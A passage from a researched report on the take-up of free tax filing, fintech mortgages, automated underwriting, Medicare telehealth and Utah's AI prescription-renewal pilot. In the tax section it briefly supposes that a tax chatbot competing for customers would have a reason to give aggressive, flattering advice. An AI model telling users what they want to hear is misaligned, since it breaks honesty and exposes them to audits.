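| Returns filed, 2025 | 2.7 million | 0.3 million |
| **Use among those aware** | **5.5%** | **4.9%** |

Awareness accounts for most of the gap between the two programs, but it does not explain why roughly 95 percent of informed, eligible people used neither. If half of all taxpayers had heard of Direct File, and the rate of use among them had stayed the same, it would have handled about 780,000 returns. That is within the range its team had expected, but only 2.4 percent of those eligible. The Treasury thinks people overstate their knowledge of Free File. If so, the true rate of use among people who know about it is somewhat higher.

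Habit is the most plausible explanation for the rest. Among eligible people who knew about Free File and did not use it, the most common reason was that they preferred their existing method, and the next was that they already filed for free another way. Commercial software also stores last year's answers, so a customer who leaves has to enter them again. People with no habit yet were easier to attract. Half of Direct File's returns came from filers under 35, compared with a third of all returns, and 76 percent came from single people, compared with 50 percent of all returns. Credit Karma's private tax service also gained customers slowly, with 2 million users in its fourth year, even though it was free and covered more kinds of income.

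Offering a free option therefore did little by itself. It saved no money for people who already filed for free, and everyone else could keep using a familiar method without making a new decision.

### Returns that the tax office prepares

Free File and Direct File removed the fee, but taxpayers still had to prepare their own returns. According to Avivi and colleagues, tax authorities in most other high-income countries largely prepare the returns of people with simple finances, using what employers and banks have reported. Paid preparers in those countries mostly serve people with complicated incomes.

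Americans seem to find prefilled returns more attractive than free software. In the MITRE survey, 37 percent preferred to have the IRS fill in their return, more than twice the share who chose Direct File. In 2025, Direct File began importing some wage data, but TIGTA found that users still had to type in part of their wage form.

A return prepared by the tax office works like an employer's default fund, since a person who does nothing, or only confirms the figures, ends up with it. Online tools that people have to seek out have lower uptake, though still far higher than Direct File's. Australia's free public filing tool handled 36 percent of taxpayers in 2020, five years after its relaunch, and Zucker and Given put the share for Germany's at about 74 percent. People had much longer to get used to both tools than to Direct File, which ran for two seasons. The two countries show that government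 tools can reach a mass market, which the American record alone might not suggest.

### Human help and AI in tax software

Tax software companies have moved towards human help, as robo-advisors did. Intuit began to offer full preparation by a human in 2021, and The Progressive Accountant's *Pro efiles soar in latest tax season report* (2021) suggested that this was a likely reason for the strong growth in professional returns that spring. If so, some returns counted as professional now come from a software company. This blurs the line between the 53 percent and the 47 percent, and growth in professional returns no longer means that customers are rejecting software brands.

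The same companies are also adding AI, such as the TurboTax agents described earlier. The evidence on preparers suggests that many customers will want someone else to take responsibility for the result.

Swider tested whether people who do their own returns would trust an AI's advice on a doubtful point. He randomly assigned a representative sample of US taxpayers to five groups. Four groups received advice from either a certified public accountant (CPA) or an AI while they filled in a hypothetical return, and the advice was either aggressive (claiming the lower tax where the law was ambiguous) or conservative. The fifth got no advice. To stop exaggerated fears of an audit from driving the answers, he set the chance of one at a realistic less than 1 percent.

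Participants who received aggressive advice from the AI reported more aggressively than those who received none, and those who received conservative advice reported more conservatively. Participants followed aggressive advice more readily than conservative advice, whether it came from the AI or the CPA. They relied less on the AI than on the CPA, mainly because they thought the CPA knew more about tax and was more committed to reducing their bill.

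The experiment measures reliance on advice, not willingness to let an AI file a return. The human and AI advisers made the same recommendations, so the experiment isolates the effect of labeling the adviser as human or AI. If the gap in reliance between the two depends on beliefs about expertise, it could narrow as people gain experience with AI advice, but people might still rely less on conservative advice. A tax chatbot competing for customers would then have a reason to tell them what they want to hear, and evidence on human preparers links the largest tax savings with more audits.

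Swider cites a 2023 study by Nay and colleagues, who put thousands of tax law questions to successive OpenAI models. Each new model did much better than the last, but GPT-4, the newest they tested, still fell short of an expert tax lawyer. Later models have since replaced GPT-4, so its score is weak evidence of how accurate a return prepared today would be. Greater accuracy would reduce p in the inequality, but it would not determine who pays L. An AI that decides which expenses to claim is also hard to describe as giving only "mechanical assistance".

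## Online mortgages

Taxpayers can prepare their own returns, but mortgage applicants need a lender's approval, and lenders in the United States usually rely on software to decide. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025) report in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* that about two thirds of the mortgages made in 2023 went through systems owned by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders. Online, or fintech, lenders have never come close to that share. Borrowers had to choose an online lender, whereas lenders chose the automated systems.

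### From application to closing

*The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2018) divides a home-purchase mortgage into three steps. The table shows how far fintech lenders had automated each step by then.

| Step | What happens | What software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application and pre-approval | The borrower reports her income and savings, and the lender says roughly how much it would lend | Collects bank statements and tax returns, checks her credit and gives an answer online | Help by telephone or email if she wants it |
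| Processing and underwriting | The lender verifies the documents, judges the risk and decides | Compares her details with employment and property records and flags gaps | Underwriters review files, and an appraiser values the home |
| Closing | The money and the deed change hands | At a few lenders, creates an electronic loan note | Complete the transfer |

When software fetches the borrower's bank statements, neither she nor a loan officer has to do that work.

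With Rocket Mortgage, introduced in 2015, the lender Quicken Loans could approve an online application in as little as eight minutes. But the house still had to be valued and the sale completed, and the average home-purchase loan took 52 days from application to closing. Fintech lenders shortened that by only about nine days.

### How many loans fintech lenders make

Fuster and colleagues classified a mortgage lender as fintech if they could get a pre-approval decision, based on a credit check, through its website. They began an application with each of 135 non-bank lenders, which make loans but take no deposits. These firms were the 100 largest non-bank lenders for home purchases and the 100 largest for refinancing, in which a borrower replaces her mortgage with a new one, with some firms on both lists. Most of the websites told the researchers to contact a loan officer or broker before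 they reached a decision. Archived copies of the websites showed roughly when each fintech lender had begun to offer online pre-approval.

Fintech lenders' share of US mortgage lending, by this test, rose from 2 percent in 2010 to 8 percent in 2016, when six lenders qualified. None of the large banks the researchers checked qualified in those years.

Two other studies counted fintech lenders differently. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) included lenders that handled nearly the whole application online without involving their staff. In *Investing in the Shadows*, Li and Zhou (2026) tracked the three largest fintech lenders and, separately, a wider group that combined the two earlier lists and added SoFi.

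| Study | Lenders counted | Share at start | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuster and colleagues | Those offering online pre-approval | 2% (2010) | 8% (2016) |
| Buchak and colleagues | Those with a nearly all-online application | 3% (2007) | 12% (2015) |
| Li and Zhou | Rocket Mortgage, Guaranteed Rate, LoanDepot | 2% (2010) | 13% (2021) |
| Li and Zhou | Combined list | 4% (2010) | 17% (2021) |

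Read as one series, these rows show a fall between 2015 and 2016 that probably never happened. Much of the difference between the studies comes from when each one starts to count a lender. Fuster and colleagues counted LoanDepot only from 2016, which added its 1.8 percent of the market to their total that year. By the same count, the three firms that Li and Zhou track had about 7 percent of the market in 2016, so 7 percent is a better starting point than 8 for the rise to 13 percent in 2021.

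All four rows show fintech lenders' shares of loan volume, not the share of loans that borrowers applied for online. They include every loan a fintech lender made, even if the borrower did most of it by telephone, and exclude online applications to lenders that failed the fintech test. The combined share peaked in 2021, and Li and Zhou's data end in 2023.

### Faster, without more defaults

Fuster and colleagues compared loans to similar borrowers in the same neighbourhood and month. Fintech lenders were about 20 percent faster from application to closing, saving 9.2 days on home purchases and 14.6 days on refinancing.

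Attracting organised people who send in their paperwork promptly seems to explain only a small part of online lenders' speed advantage. If it explained most of it, other lenders should have slowed down considerably as they lost such customers, but they slowed by less than a day, about a tenth of the gap. Online lenders also gained most in places where mortgages had been slow in 2010, so impatience with existing lenders was probably one reason for switching.

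The extra speed did not lead to more defaults. Fintech customers with loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which serves borrowers with small deposits or weak credit, were about 25 percent less likely to fall at least 90 days behind. Three of the researchers suggest in *How Is Technology Changing the Mortgage Market?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2018) that automated checks may catch more fraud. More careful borrowers may also prefer to apply online. Buchak and colleagues found almost no difference in defaults between fintech lenders and banks on loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought.

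### Whether online loans were cheaper

Automation did not generally make loans cheaper for borrowers. On loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Buchak and colleagues found that fintech lenders charged 13 basis points (0.13 percentage points) more than banks did to similar borrowers in the same area and quarter. They charged 14 to 16 basis points more than other non-bank lenders. Fintech lenders charged FHA borrowers, who tend to have less money, about 3 basis points less than other non-banks did.

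Buchak and colleagues concluded that fintech lenders competed mainly on convenience, but a premium of 13 basis points is a lot to pay for it. On a $300,000 loan, the premium costs about $390 in the first year and roughly $1,900 over five years. At the Treasury's $21.60 an hour, $1,900 equals nearly 90 hours of a borrower's time. An online application is unlikely to save anyone that much work, so either borrowers valued speed and privacy for their own sake or many did not know they could pay less.

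As further evidence, Buchak and colleagues point out that borrowers with the best credit scores, who we would expect to be most able to afford convenience, paid an even higher premium. The extra was only 0.6 basis points, or $18 a year on a $300,000 loan. The researchers do not rule out that fintech lenders were better at charging each customer the most that customer would accept.

They also estimated how attractive each kind of lender was to borrowers, using a model in which people weigh the interest rate against everything else about a lender, which the model calls quality. Comparing a fintech lender (f) with another non-bank (n), the difference in quality is

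q_f − q_n = α(r_f − r_n) + ln(s_f / s_n)

Here r is the interest rate, s is the lender's market share, and α is borrowers' sensitivity to rates. The reasoning is that a lender that charges more and still wins more customers must offer something they like. Suppose α is 0.6 per percentage point, and the fintech lender charges 0.15 percentage points more and has three times the market share. Its quality advantage is 0.6 × 0.15 + ln 3 = 0.09 + 1.10 = 1.19, with more than nine tenths coming from market share. A successful television campaign would raise this figure just as a better website would.

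Buchak and colleagues used this model to attribute about 30 percent of non-bank lenders' growth between 2008 and 2015 to online technology and about 60 percent to tighter regulation of banks. They also found that non-banks gained more in counties whose banks had faced more lawsuits, larger increases in capital or stricter supervision. This finding supports the 60 percent figure without relying on the model.

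### Why borrowers left the banks

Non-bank lenders' share of US mortgages rose from 27 percent in 2010 to 64 percent in 2021. The three largest fintech firms accounted for about 31 percent of that increase, according to Li and Zhou. Most of the rest went to lenders that still relied heavily on loan officers.

To see which lenders were investing in technology, Li and Zhou matched online job advertisements from 2010 to 2023 to lending records and counted those for computer specialists. Banks and large lenders were the most likely to advertise for them. When the three fintech firms gained market share in a bank's area, the bank tended to advertise for more computer staff, while other non-banks responded little or cut back.

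A local housing boom could have caused both the fintech firms' growth and the banks' hiring, so Li and Zhou predicted the firms' growth in each county from their growth elsewhere in the region and their earlier position in the county. They still found the banks' response when they used these predictions.

They then built a model in which lenders decide each year whether to pay for technology that makes them more productive. Three forces change over time, and Li and Zhou set each one to fit a different part of the record:

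- **Demand** matches the total amount of lending.
- **Technology** matches the share of lenders that invest in it.
- **Regulation** matches the banks' share of the market.

Li and Zhou simulate the mortgage market with one force removed at a time. Without tighter regulation, the non-bank sector would not have expanded. Technology helped the fintech firms, but other non-banks had no general technological lead. Li and Zhou also list strong demand, which low interest rates stimulated, among the main causes of the expansion. But removing the changes in demand reduces total lending and leaves market shares almost the same, so demand better explains why non-banks made so many loans than why they took business from banks.

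The model also assumes that borrowers choose between types of lender only on price, so they cannot develop a preference for applying online. If people did come to prefer online lenders, the model would attribute the banks' losses to regulation or technology. Buchak and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness, because it treats whatever raises a fintech lender's share relative to other non-banks as something borrowers like. Neither study measures preference directly, and customers can move to an online lender because their bank stopped offering a loan, even if their preferences have not changed.

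Li and Zhou simulated the mortgage market from 2024 to 2033 under weak demand and looser bank regulation. In the simulation, non-banks, including fintech lenders, lost market share even though they kept their technological advantage. If that happens, a falling fintech share would be poor evidence that borrowers had lost interest in applying online.

### Buying a home and refinancing

Fintech lenders do much more of their business in refinancing than in home purchases. Buchak and colleagues found that, among loans from non-banks, a refinancing was nearly 20 percentage points more likely than a purchase loan to come from a fintech lender. A homeowner who refinances does not have to negotiate with a seller, and much of the checking took place when she bought the house.

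Their market share therefore depends on interest rates. Suppose fintech lenders make 20 percent of refinancing loans and 5 percent of purchase loans. When refinancing is 60 percent of the market, their overall share is 14 percent. When refinancing falls to 20 percent of the market, their share drops to 8 percent, even though borrowers' preferences haven't changed. The 2021 peak came when rates were unusually low, so part of it was probably temporary.

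Refinancing customers have also been through the process before. Fuster and colleagues found that fintech lending rose with borrowers' age, and people in the industry told them that first-time buyers often wanted to talk to someone in person. Better internet access made little difference, and fintech lending did not increase in Kansas City when Google installed fast broadband there.

An easier application led more people to refinance. An 8-percentage-point rise in fintech lenders' share of a county's refinancing was associated with about 10 percent more refinancing. The effect was strongest among homeowners for whom refinancing had just become worthwhile and weaker among those who had been overpaying by a wide margin. The letters about free tax filing also did not have their largest effect on the people with the most to gain.

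Home buyers also get lender recommendations. In the National Survey of Mortgage Originations, a US government survey, 54 percent of 10,343 home buyers between 2018 and 2022 said a recommendation from a real estate agent or builder was important in choosing their lender. No other factor scored higher, according to *Market Power in Mortgage Pricing* (Zhang, Barwick and colleagues, 2026).

Zhang and colleagues linked 81,306 agents to the loan officers their clients used. They estimated that borrowers who followed a referral paid 18.6 basis points more, or $569 a year on an average loan of $306,000. These borrowers approached 12 percent fewer lenders and closed only one or two days sooner.

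Clients of one real estate agent might use the same loan officer without a referral, because he is nearby or well known. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues estimated which lenders people choose when they refinance, usually without an agent, and used this to predict which lenders home buyers would have chosen on their own. They attributed any concentration beyond that prediction to referrals. The method's weakness is that a buyer with a deadline may want things that a homeowner refinancing at leisure does not, such as a loan officer her agent can telephone. Still, even borrowers with excellent credit, who had little risk of rejection, paid 9.3 basis points more when they used a referred officer.

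Online lenders therefore compete with a trusted person's advice when someone buys a home, but much less often when someone refinances. Fintech lenders' higher rates may have been no worse than what many referred buyers were already paying, although the two estimates cover different years and kinds of loan.

### Automated underwriting

Underwriting, or deciding whether a loan is an acceptable risk, was mostly manual in the early 1990s. Freddie Mac tested an automated system called Loan Prospector with a few lenders in 1994 and released it the next year. Fannie Mae introduced its own, Desktop Underwriter, at about the same time. A lender entered the details of the borrower and the property, and for most loans Loan Prospector returned either "accept" or "caution". A loan marked "caution" could still qualify, but a human underwriter had to review it.

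By the July after its release, 700 lenders were using Loan Prospector to score more than 1,000 mortgages a week, according to American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*. That is fewer than two loans a week per lender, so the software's share of lenders was well ahead of its share of loans. Use grew quickly during the refinancing boom of 1998. By 2002 the two systems and lenders' own versions handled about two thirds of all home mortgages, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006). Loan Prospector alone assessed 8.2 million loans in 2002 and 9.5 million in 2003, according to Mortgage Daily's *9.5 Million Loans Underwritten by Loan Prospector in 2003*.

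Government-backed loans followed. In 2000, 29.9 percent of FHA loans went through an automated system, and officials expected 40 percent the following year, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *AU Systems Take Hold in Government Market*.

Automated underwriting took about seven years to reach two thirds of the market, while fintech lenders went from 4 to 17 percent in eleven years, even by the most generous count. Lenders had strong reasons to adopt the systems. An "accept" showed that a loan met the standards of the two companies most likely to buy it, and Freddie Mac said its system cut costs by $300 to $650 a loan. Borrowers did not need to change their habits, because they could still sit across a desk from a loan officer, who typed their details into the program. They were like workers in an employer's default fund, except that they were probably never notified.

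Johnson and Tzur-Ilan studied the systems' effects by comparing lenders that adopted Loan Prospector early with lenders that adopted Desktop Underwriter. Loan Prospector used new statistical rules from the start, while the first versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly automated the old manual rules. Lenders generally picked the system of the company they already sold loans to, so the choice had little to do with their borrowers.

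Automation shortened processing by only about four days, but the new rules mattered more. Lenders using Loan Prospector made about 10 percent more loans that were large relative to the borrower's income, and house prices rose faster where those lenders were more common. Borrowers could borrow more because of an algorithm they had never chosen and may not have known about.

### AI loan agents

Lenders began introducing AI loan agents in 2025 and 2026, after the period that all these studies cover. Li and Zhou found that only 3.1 percent of mortgage lenders' job advertisements listed AI skills in 2022. This share is a weak guide to how fast the agents will spread, because lenders can buy them ready-made, just as hundreds adopted Loan Prospector without building anything.

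An AI agent that a lender uses to answer questions and chase missing documents could spread as automated underwriting did, without borrowers choosing it.

An AI agent that works for the borrower would first have to persuade her to use it. It could ask a dozen lenders for quotes, which few people do. If it saved her the 18.6 basis points that Zhang and colleagues attribute to referrals, she would save $569 a year on the average loan. But she would need to set it up just when her real estate agent was recommending someone to call.

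## Telehealth

Until March 2020, Medicare paid for video visits only in narrow circumstances, so most older Americans could not see a doctor that way even if they wanted to, whereas home buyers could apply for a mortgage online as soon as a lender offered it. After the government relaxed the Medicare rules that month, telehealth rose from almost none of the program's outpatient visits to about 40 percent within weeks. By 2023 its share had settled at about 6 percent.

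### Before and after March 2020

*What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026), an explainer from the health policy research group KFF, describes how Medicare's rules changed in March 2020. Before then, a patient generally had to live in a rural area and travel to a clinic or another approved site for a video visit with a clinician elsewhere. The clinician had to have treated her within the past three years, and telephone calls did not count. Since then, Medicare patients anywhere in the country have been able to have these visits at home, by video or telephone, with clinicians they have never met.

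The best figures on volume come from Lee, Chun and colleagues at the University of Michigan, who analysed every claim in traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors directly. *Telehealth and Outpatient Utilization*, an early version of their work, puts telehealth at 0.1 percent of outpatient visits in 2019 and 41.0 percent in April 2020. The April share was so high partly because total visits had fallen from the usual 907 or so a month per 1,000 people to 565, of which 231 were remote. If patients had made their usual number of visits, those 231 would have been 26 percent of the total.

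The table sets this volume share beside CMS's user share for each year.

| Year | User share | Volume share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | 0.1% |
| 2020 | 48% | 41.0% in April |
| 2021 | 34% | 9.7% |
| 2022 | 29% | 7.5% |
| 2023 | 25% | 6.2% |
| 2024 | 25% | 6.0% (to June) |
| 2025 | 23% | |

The share of patients who use telehealth also depends on the length of the period measured. KFF reports that 12.5 percent of eligible patients used it in the second quarter of 2025, about half the figure for the whole year. KFF says current use is nearly twice the pre-pandemic level, but its baseline is the first quarter of 2020, which includes the first weeks under the new rules. Remote visits per patient have risen about fiftyfold since 2019.

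Younger Americans use telehealth at a similar rate. *National Trends in Telehealth Utilization, 2020–2023*, which uses a survey of the whole population, reports that telehealth made up 4.5 percent of visits in 2021 and about the same share through 2023. About 12 percent of Americans had a remote visit in each of those years.

### Primary care

Bartelt, Higgs and colleagues (2026), in *Telehealth Use for Primary Care Visits Has Stabilized*, studied 411 million primary care visits for the research arm of Epic, a company that supplies hospitals with medical records software. Telehealth fell from just over 8 percent of these visits in July 2022 to just under 6 percent in October 2025. Most of the decline had happened by mid-2023. October 2025 was during a lapse in Medicare payment, which may have lowered the final figure slightly.

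Patients in metropolitan areas used telehealth for about twice as large a share of their visits as patients in rural areas and small towns. Medicare's old rules had reserved telehealth mainly for rural patients, who have the furthest to travel, but those patients used it less than others once everyone could. One reason may be poor internet connections. *Broadband still a barrier to telehealth adoption, study finds* (Wicklund, 2026) reports that about 12 million Americans, most of them rural, lack a connection good enough for telehealth.

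Adults aged 25 to 39 had more than 10 percent of their primary care visits remotely, compared with less than 2 percent for children under three. People who preferred to speak Chinese, Spanish, Russian, Portuguese or Persian used telehealth much more than English speakers. Health Capital Topics' *Telehealth Utilization Stabilizes as Legislative Uncertainty Persists* reports that Epic's head of research suggested translation services and shorter travel as possible reasons.

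### Whether easier visits led to more visits

Congress has hesitated to make the new rules permanent partly because easier visits could lead to more visits and higher spending. To test this, Lee, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase for specialties*, compared three groups of specialties with different levels of telehealth use. The study covers 60.5 million patients aged 65 and over, and 539 million visits between January 2019 and June 2024.

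| Specialties | Telehealth share of visits, 2021–2024 | Change in total visits since before the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly surgical, such as orthopaedics and ophthalmology | 5.3% | −14% |
| Primary care and many others | 9.1% | −17% |
| Psychiatry and psychology | 43.8% | −18% |

The surgical group is the control in a difference-in-differences comparison, the method Reher and Sokolinski used on Wealthfront's clients. Anything that affected all of medicine, such as patients postponing care, should show up in surgery too. If telehealth encouraged people to see doctors more often, visits to psychiatrists should have risen relative to visits to surgeons, but they fell slightly more.

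Part of the fall in all three groups probably comes from patients leaving traditional Medicare for private plans. The early version of the study avoids this problem by counting visits per patient. It shows that orthopaedic visits were the same in 2024 as in 2019, while primary care visits fell by 11 percent and mental health visits by 18 percent.

The comparison doesn't prove that patients didn't want more care. If psychiatrists were already fully booked, extra demand would have lengthened waits instead of adding visits. Lee himself raised the shortage of clinicians in the University of Michigan's *With telehealth coverage on the brink* (2026). KFF cites earlier research that found modest increases in visits and spending in the regions and health systems that used telehealth most.

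In mental health care, remote visits replaced in-person visits almost one for one. *Telehealth vs In-Person Outpatient Mental Health Service Use and Spending*, a RAND study by McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), analysed the claims of 9.5 million Medicare patients. For every 100,000 patients, monthly in-person claims fell by about 3,500, from 8,839 before the pandemic to 5,361 in 2021 to 2023, while remote claims rose by about 3,800, from 194 to 4,034.

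### Why mental health is different

McBain and colleagues found that the remote share of mental health claims rose from 2.1 percent before the pandemic to 54.4 percent in its first months, then fell to 42.9 percent afterwards. Terrence Liu of the University of Utah and his colleagues estimated that Medicare patients had more than 45 percent of their mental health visits remotely, compared with 3.3 percent of other visits, according to HealthDay's *Use of Telehealth Much Greater for Mental Health Versus Non-Mental Health Conditions* (2026).

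Other conditions still produce almost as many remote visits as mental health does, because they account for far more appointments overall. University of Utah Health's *Virtual health care is not just for mental health, study finds* gives Liu's totals as 31 million remote visits a year for mental health and 29 million for everything else. By these figures, mental health accounts for roughly 7 percent of Medicare's outpatient visits and about half of its remote ones.

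There are several possible reasons for the difference, and the data support some better than others.

Psychiatrists rarely need to touch their patients, and in an American Medical Association (AMA) survey reported by Health Capital Topics, 68.2 percent of them held more than a fifth of their weekly visits by telehealth. The figure was 24.2 percent for endocrinologists, who manage diabetes largely from test results, but only 1.8 percent for ophthalmologists, who need instruments to look into the eye. Orthopaedic surgeons, who have to feel and move a joint, conduct only about 1 percent of their Medicare visits remotely. Surgical specialties as a whole use telehealth a little, perhaps for follow-up appointments.

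Mental health patients also tend to see the same clinician many times, so they already know each other when they meet on a screen. Familiarity alone can't explain why these patients use telehealth more, because people with diabetes or high blood pressure also see the same doctor for years and mostly go in person. Frequent visits also increase the time that telehealth saves. If each trip takes an hour, a patient with weekly therapy saves about 50 hours a year, worth $1,080 at the Treasury's rate of $21.60 an hour. A patient with two blood pressure checks a year saves two hours, worth $43.

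Stigma is harder to test. Some patients may prefer video because nobody will see them in a psychiatrist's waiting room. If that were the main reason, we would expect the most stigmatised conditions to have the highest remote shares. The estimates by McBain and colleagues imply remote shares of 36 percent for anxiety, 44 percent for both depression and schizophrenia, and 52 percent for bipolar disorder. Schizophrenia probably carries more stigma than depression but has the same share, so stigma explains the pattern poorly. Total claims were only 4 percent higher after the pandemic than before, so telehealth also doesn't seem to have brought in many people who had been avoiding treatment. A shortage of therapists could have hidden the demand, though.

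That shortage probably mattered most before 2020. *Trends in Outpatient Telemedicine Utilization Among Rural Medicare Beneficiaries, 2010 to 2019* (Barnett, Huskamp and colleagues, 2021) found that people with serious mental illness already accounted for a disproportionate share of remote visits. These patients generally still had to travel to a clinic and sit in its waiting room, so they were probably drawn by access to a clinician who did not work nearby. But a shortage doesn't explain why rural patients, who have fewer clinicians to choose from, now use telehealth less than urban patients.

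The lack of a physical examination is therefore the best-supported explanation, and frequent visits probably add to its effect. Different rules may also help sustain remote mental health care. Congress made Medicare's coverage of it permanent in a 2021 law, so therapists could plan around it. The law can't have caused the initial difference, because the remote share had already passed 50 percent in 2020.

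### The payment lapse of 2025

For most other care, Congress extended the new rules for a few months or years at a time. They expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, and Congress reinstated them on 12 November. For 43 days, clinicians who saw patients remotely for anything other than mental health and a few exempt services did not know whether Medicare would pay them. Patients received letters warning that they might have to pay the whole cost, according to the University of Michigan, or saying that the clinic had cancelled the appointment or changed it to an office visit. Disabled patients had the most to lose. Roll Call's *Doctors cancel telehealth appointments as Medicare coverage lapses* (2025) reported that nearly 30 percent of them had used telehealth in the first quarter of 2025, compared with about 11 percent of patients who qualified by age.

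*Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown* (Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) compares Epic's records from the first 17 days of October with those from the previous three months. The share of visits held remotely fell by 24 percent for patients in traditional Medicare. (A fall of this size would take a share of 5.0 percent down to 3.8 percent.) It fell by 13 percent for patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover about half of Medicare's patients and can pay for telehealth even when traditional Medicare does not.

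If the lapse had not affected Medicare Advantage, the 13 percent would be due to something else that happened that autumn, and the lapse would account for only the remaining 11 points. But many clinics probably cancelled remote appointments without checking which kind of Medicare each patient had, so the true effect is likely between 11 and 24 percent.

The lapse did not apply to mental health, so that range understates how strongly other patients and clinicians reacted. If half of the remote visits were for mental health, as in Liu's national estimate, and none of these stopped, the other half must have fallen by nearly 50 percent to bring the total down by 24 percent. That drop would be smaller if the hospitals and clinics in Epic's records handle less mental health care than the country as a whole.

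In some states, including Florida, New York and Washington, remote visits fell by nearly 40 percent or more. The federal rules were the same everywhere, so clinics must have reacted differently to the same uncertainty. Some could afford to wait for Congress to pay them later, as it eventually did. A permanent end to payment would therefore probably have a larger effect than the lapse did.

Kyles suggests that the lapse could also help explain why the user share fell from 25 percent in 2024 to 23 percent in 2025. After another lapse of a few days, a law signed on 3 February 2026 extended the rules to 31 December 2027.

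Payment rates seem to matter as well as permission. *Does Paying the Same Sustain Telehealth?* reviews research on laws that require insurers to pay as much for a remote visit as for an in-person one. Among community health centres, telehealth settled at 42 percent of visits by April 2021 where such laws applied and 29 percent where they did not. States that pass these laws may also favour telehealth in other ways.

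Between 2021 and 2024, however, Medicare's rules stayed almost the same while telehealth's share of visits fell from 9.7 to 6.0 percent, so patients or clinicians must have chosen to go back to the office. Claims can't show which group chose, and a patient can only choose a video visit if her clinician offers one. In the first half of 2025, only 29.6 percent of clinicians who saw Medicare patients held any remote visits with them, according to Mehrotra and colleagues. *In a challenging financial landscape, health systems adjust virtual care programs* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that Dartmouth Health and Mass General Brigham are also cutting back, and that experts blame tight finances rather than a loss of faith in virtual care.

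Telehealth changes how patients see a clinician, so its 6 percent share is weak evidence about whether they would rely on software. A video visit still takes up a clinician's time, which is probably one reason total visits did not grow. Software that made the decision itself would not be limited by clinicians' time.

### AI that renews prescriptions

A chatbot that answers a health question gives advice, but the user still has to decide what to do and see a doctor for a prescription. An AI that renews a prescription makes a decision that a clinician used to make. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah granted a waiver for a trial, and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene.

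In January 2026, Utah signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company. Its AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. The trial began with 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals (2026)*. The state has since removed one of them. The AI may not write new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs.

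The agreement has three phases. In the first, which covers 250 patients, a physician must authorise every renewal. In the second, physicians check 10 percent of cases, and in the third, a random sample. Seven months after the start, the trial was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Patients were still relying on a physician with AI help, and only the later phases would require them to rely on the AI.

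The state published results for the first five months in May. The table converts the percentages into a typical 100 requests.

| The AI's decision | Requests | What the reviewing physician thought |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72 | Agreed with 66 and wanted more information for 6 |
| Refer to a physician | 28 | Agreed with 19 and thought 9 overly cautious |

A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned and usually approved them. At least one of the two physicians approved 97 percent of the 72 renewals the AI recommended, leaving about 2 that neither approved. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the AI to approve more requests. That would reduce the 9 unnecessary referrals but could also increase doubtful renewals. The state's AI office said it was not rushing to make the change, according to TechTarget's *Physicians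 mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

These results are encouraging but limited. The sample was small, and the reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. The physicians also reviewed information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed the same things it did. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who asks for more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the AI can't.

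Agreement between physicians and the AI also doesn't show that patients are better off. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident but that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. The state plans to measure most benefits in later phases.

The trial offers even less evidence about demand. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts" but gave no number. He attributes about 30 percent of patients' failure to take their medicine to trouble getting the prescription, such as having no refills left. If he is right, many of Doctronic's users would otherwise go without the drug, much as Wealthfront's small savers would otherwise have gone without advice. High uptake among such people would not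 show that patients who can easily reach a doctor would also choose Doctronic.

Doctors' organisations have objected to the trial. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for it to stop, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it. The board argued that a renewal is a new clinical decision, because the doctor has to check for side effects and interactions with other drugs. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by TechTarget, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for errors and warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an AI tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny.

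Utah has widened the range of decisions AI can make through new approvals rather than changes to Doctronic's agreement. In October 2026 it allowed Nolla Health's AI to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review and prices from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state also has trials with Legion Health and August AI. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, two of the state's large hospital systems, have signed on. If hospitals offer the AI to their patients, many people may first use it because their usual clinic suggested it.

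## Which factors governed uptake across the cases

Telehealth grew quickly when Medicare began to pay for it, and target-date funds did when employers began to choose them. Robo-advisors had neither advantage and stayed small. The cases also differ in other ways, any of which might explain the difference in uptake. The table lists nine factors, from the best supported by evidence to the least. The uptake figures have different denominators, so they give only a rough order.

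| | Robo-advisors | Target-date funds | Tax software | Online mortgages | Telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uptake (volume share)** | 2% of retail assets | 45% of assets in Vanguard's plans | 40% of returns | 17% of loans at the 2021 peak | 6% of Medicare outpatient visits |
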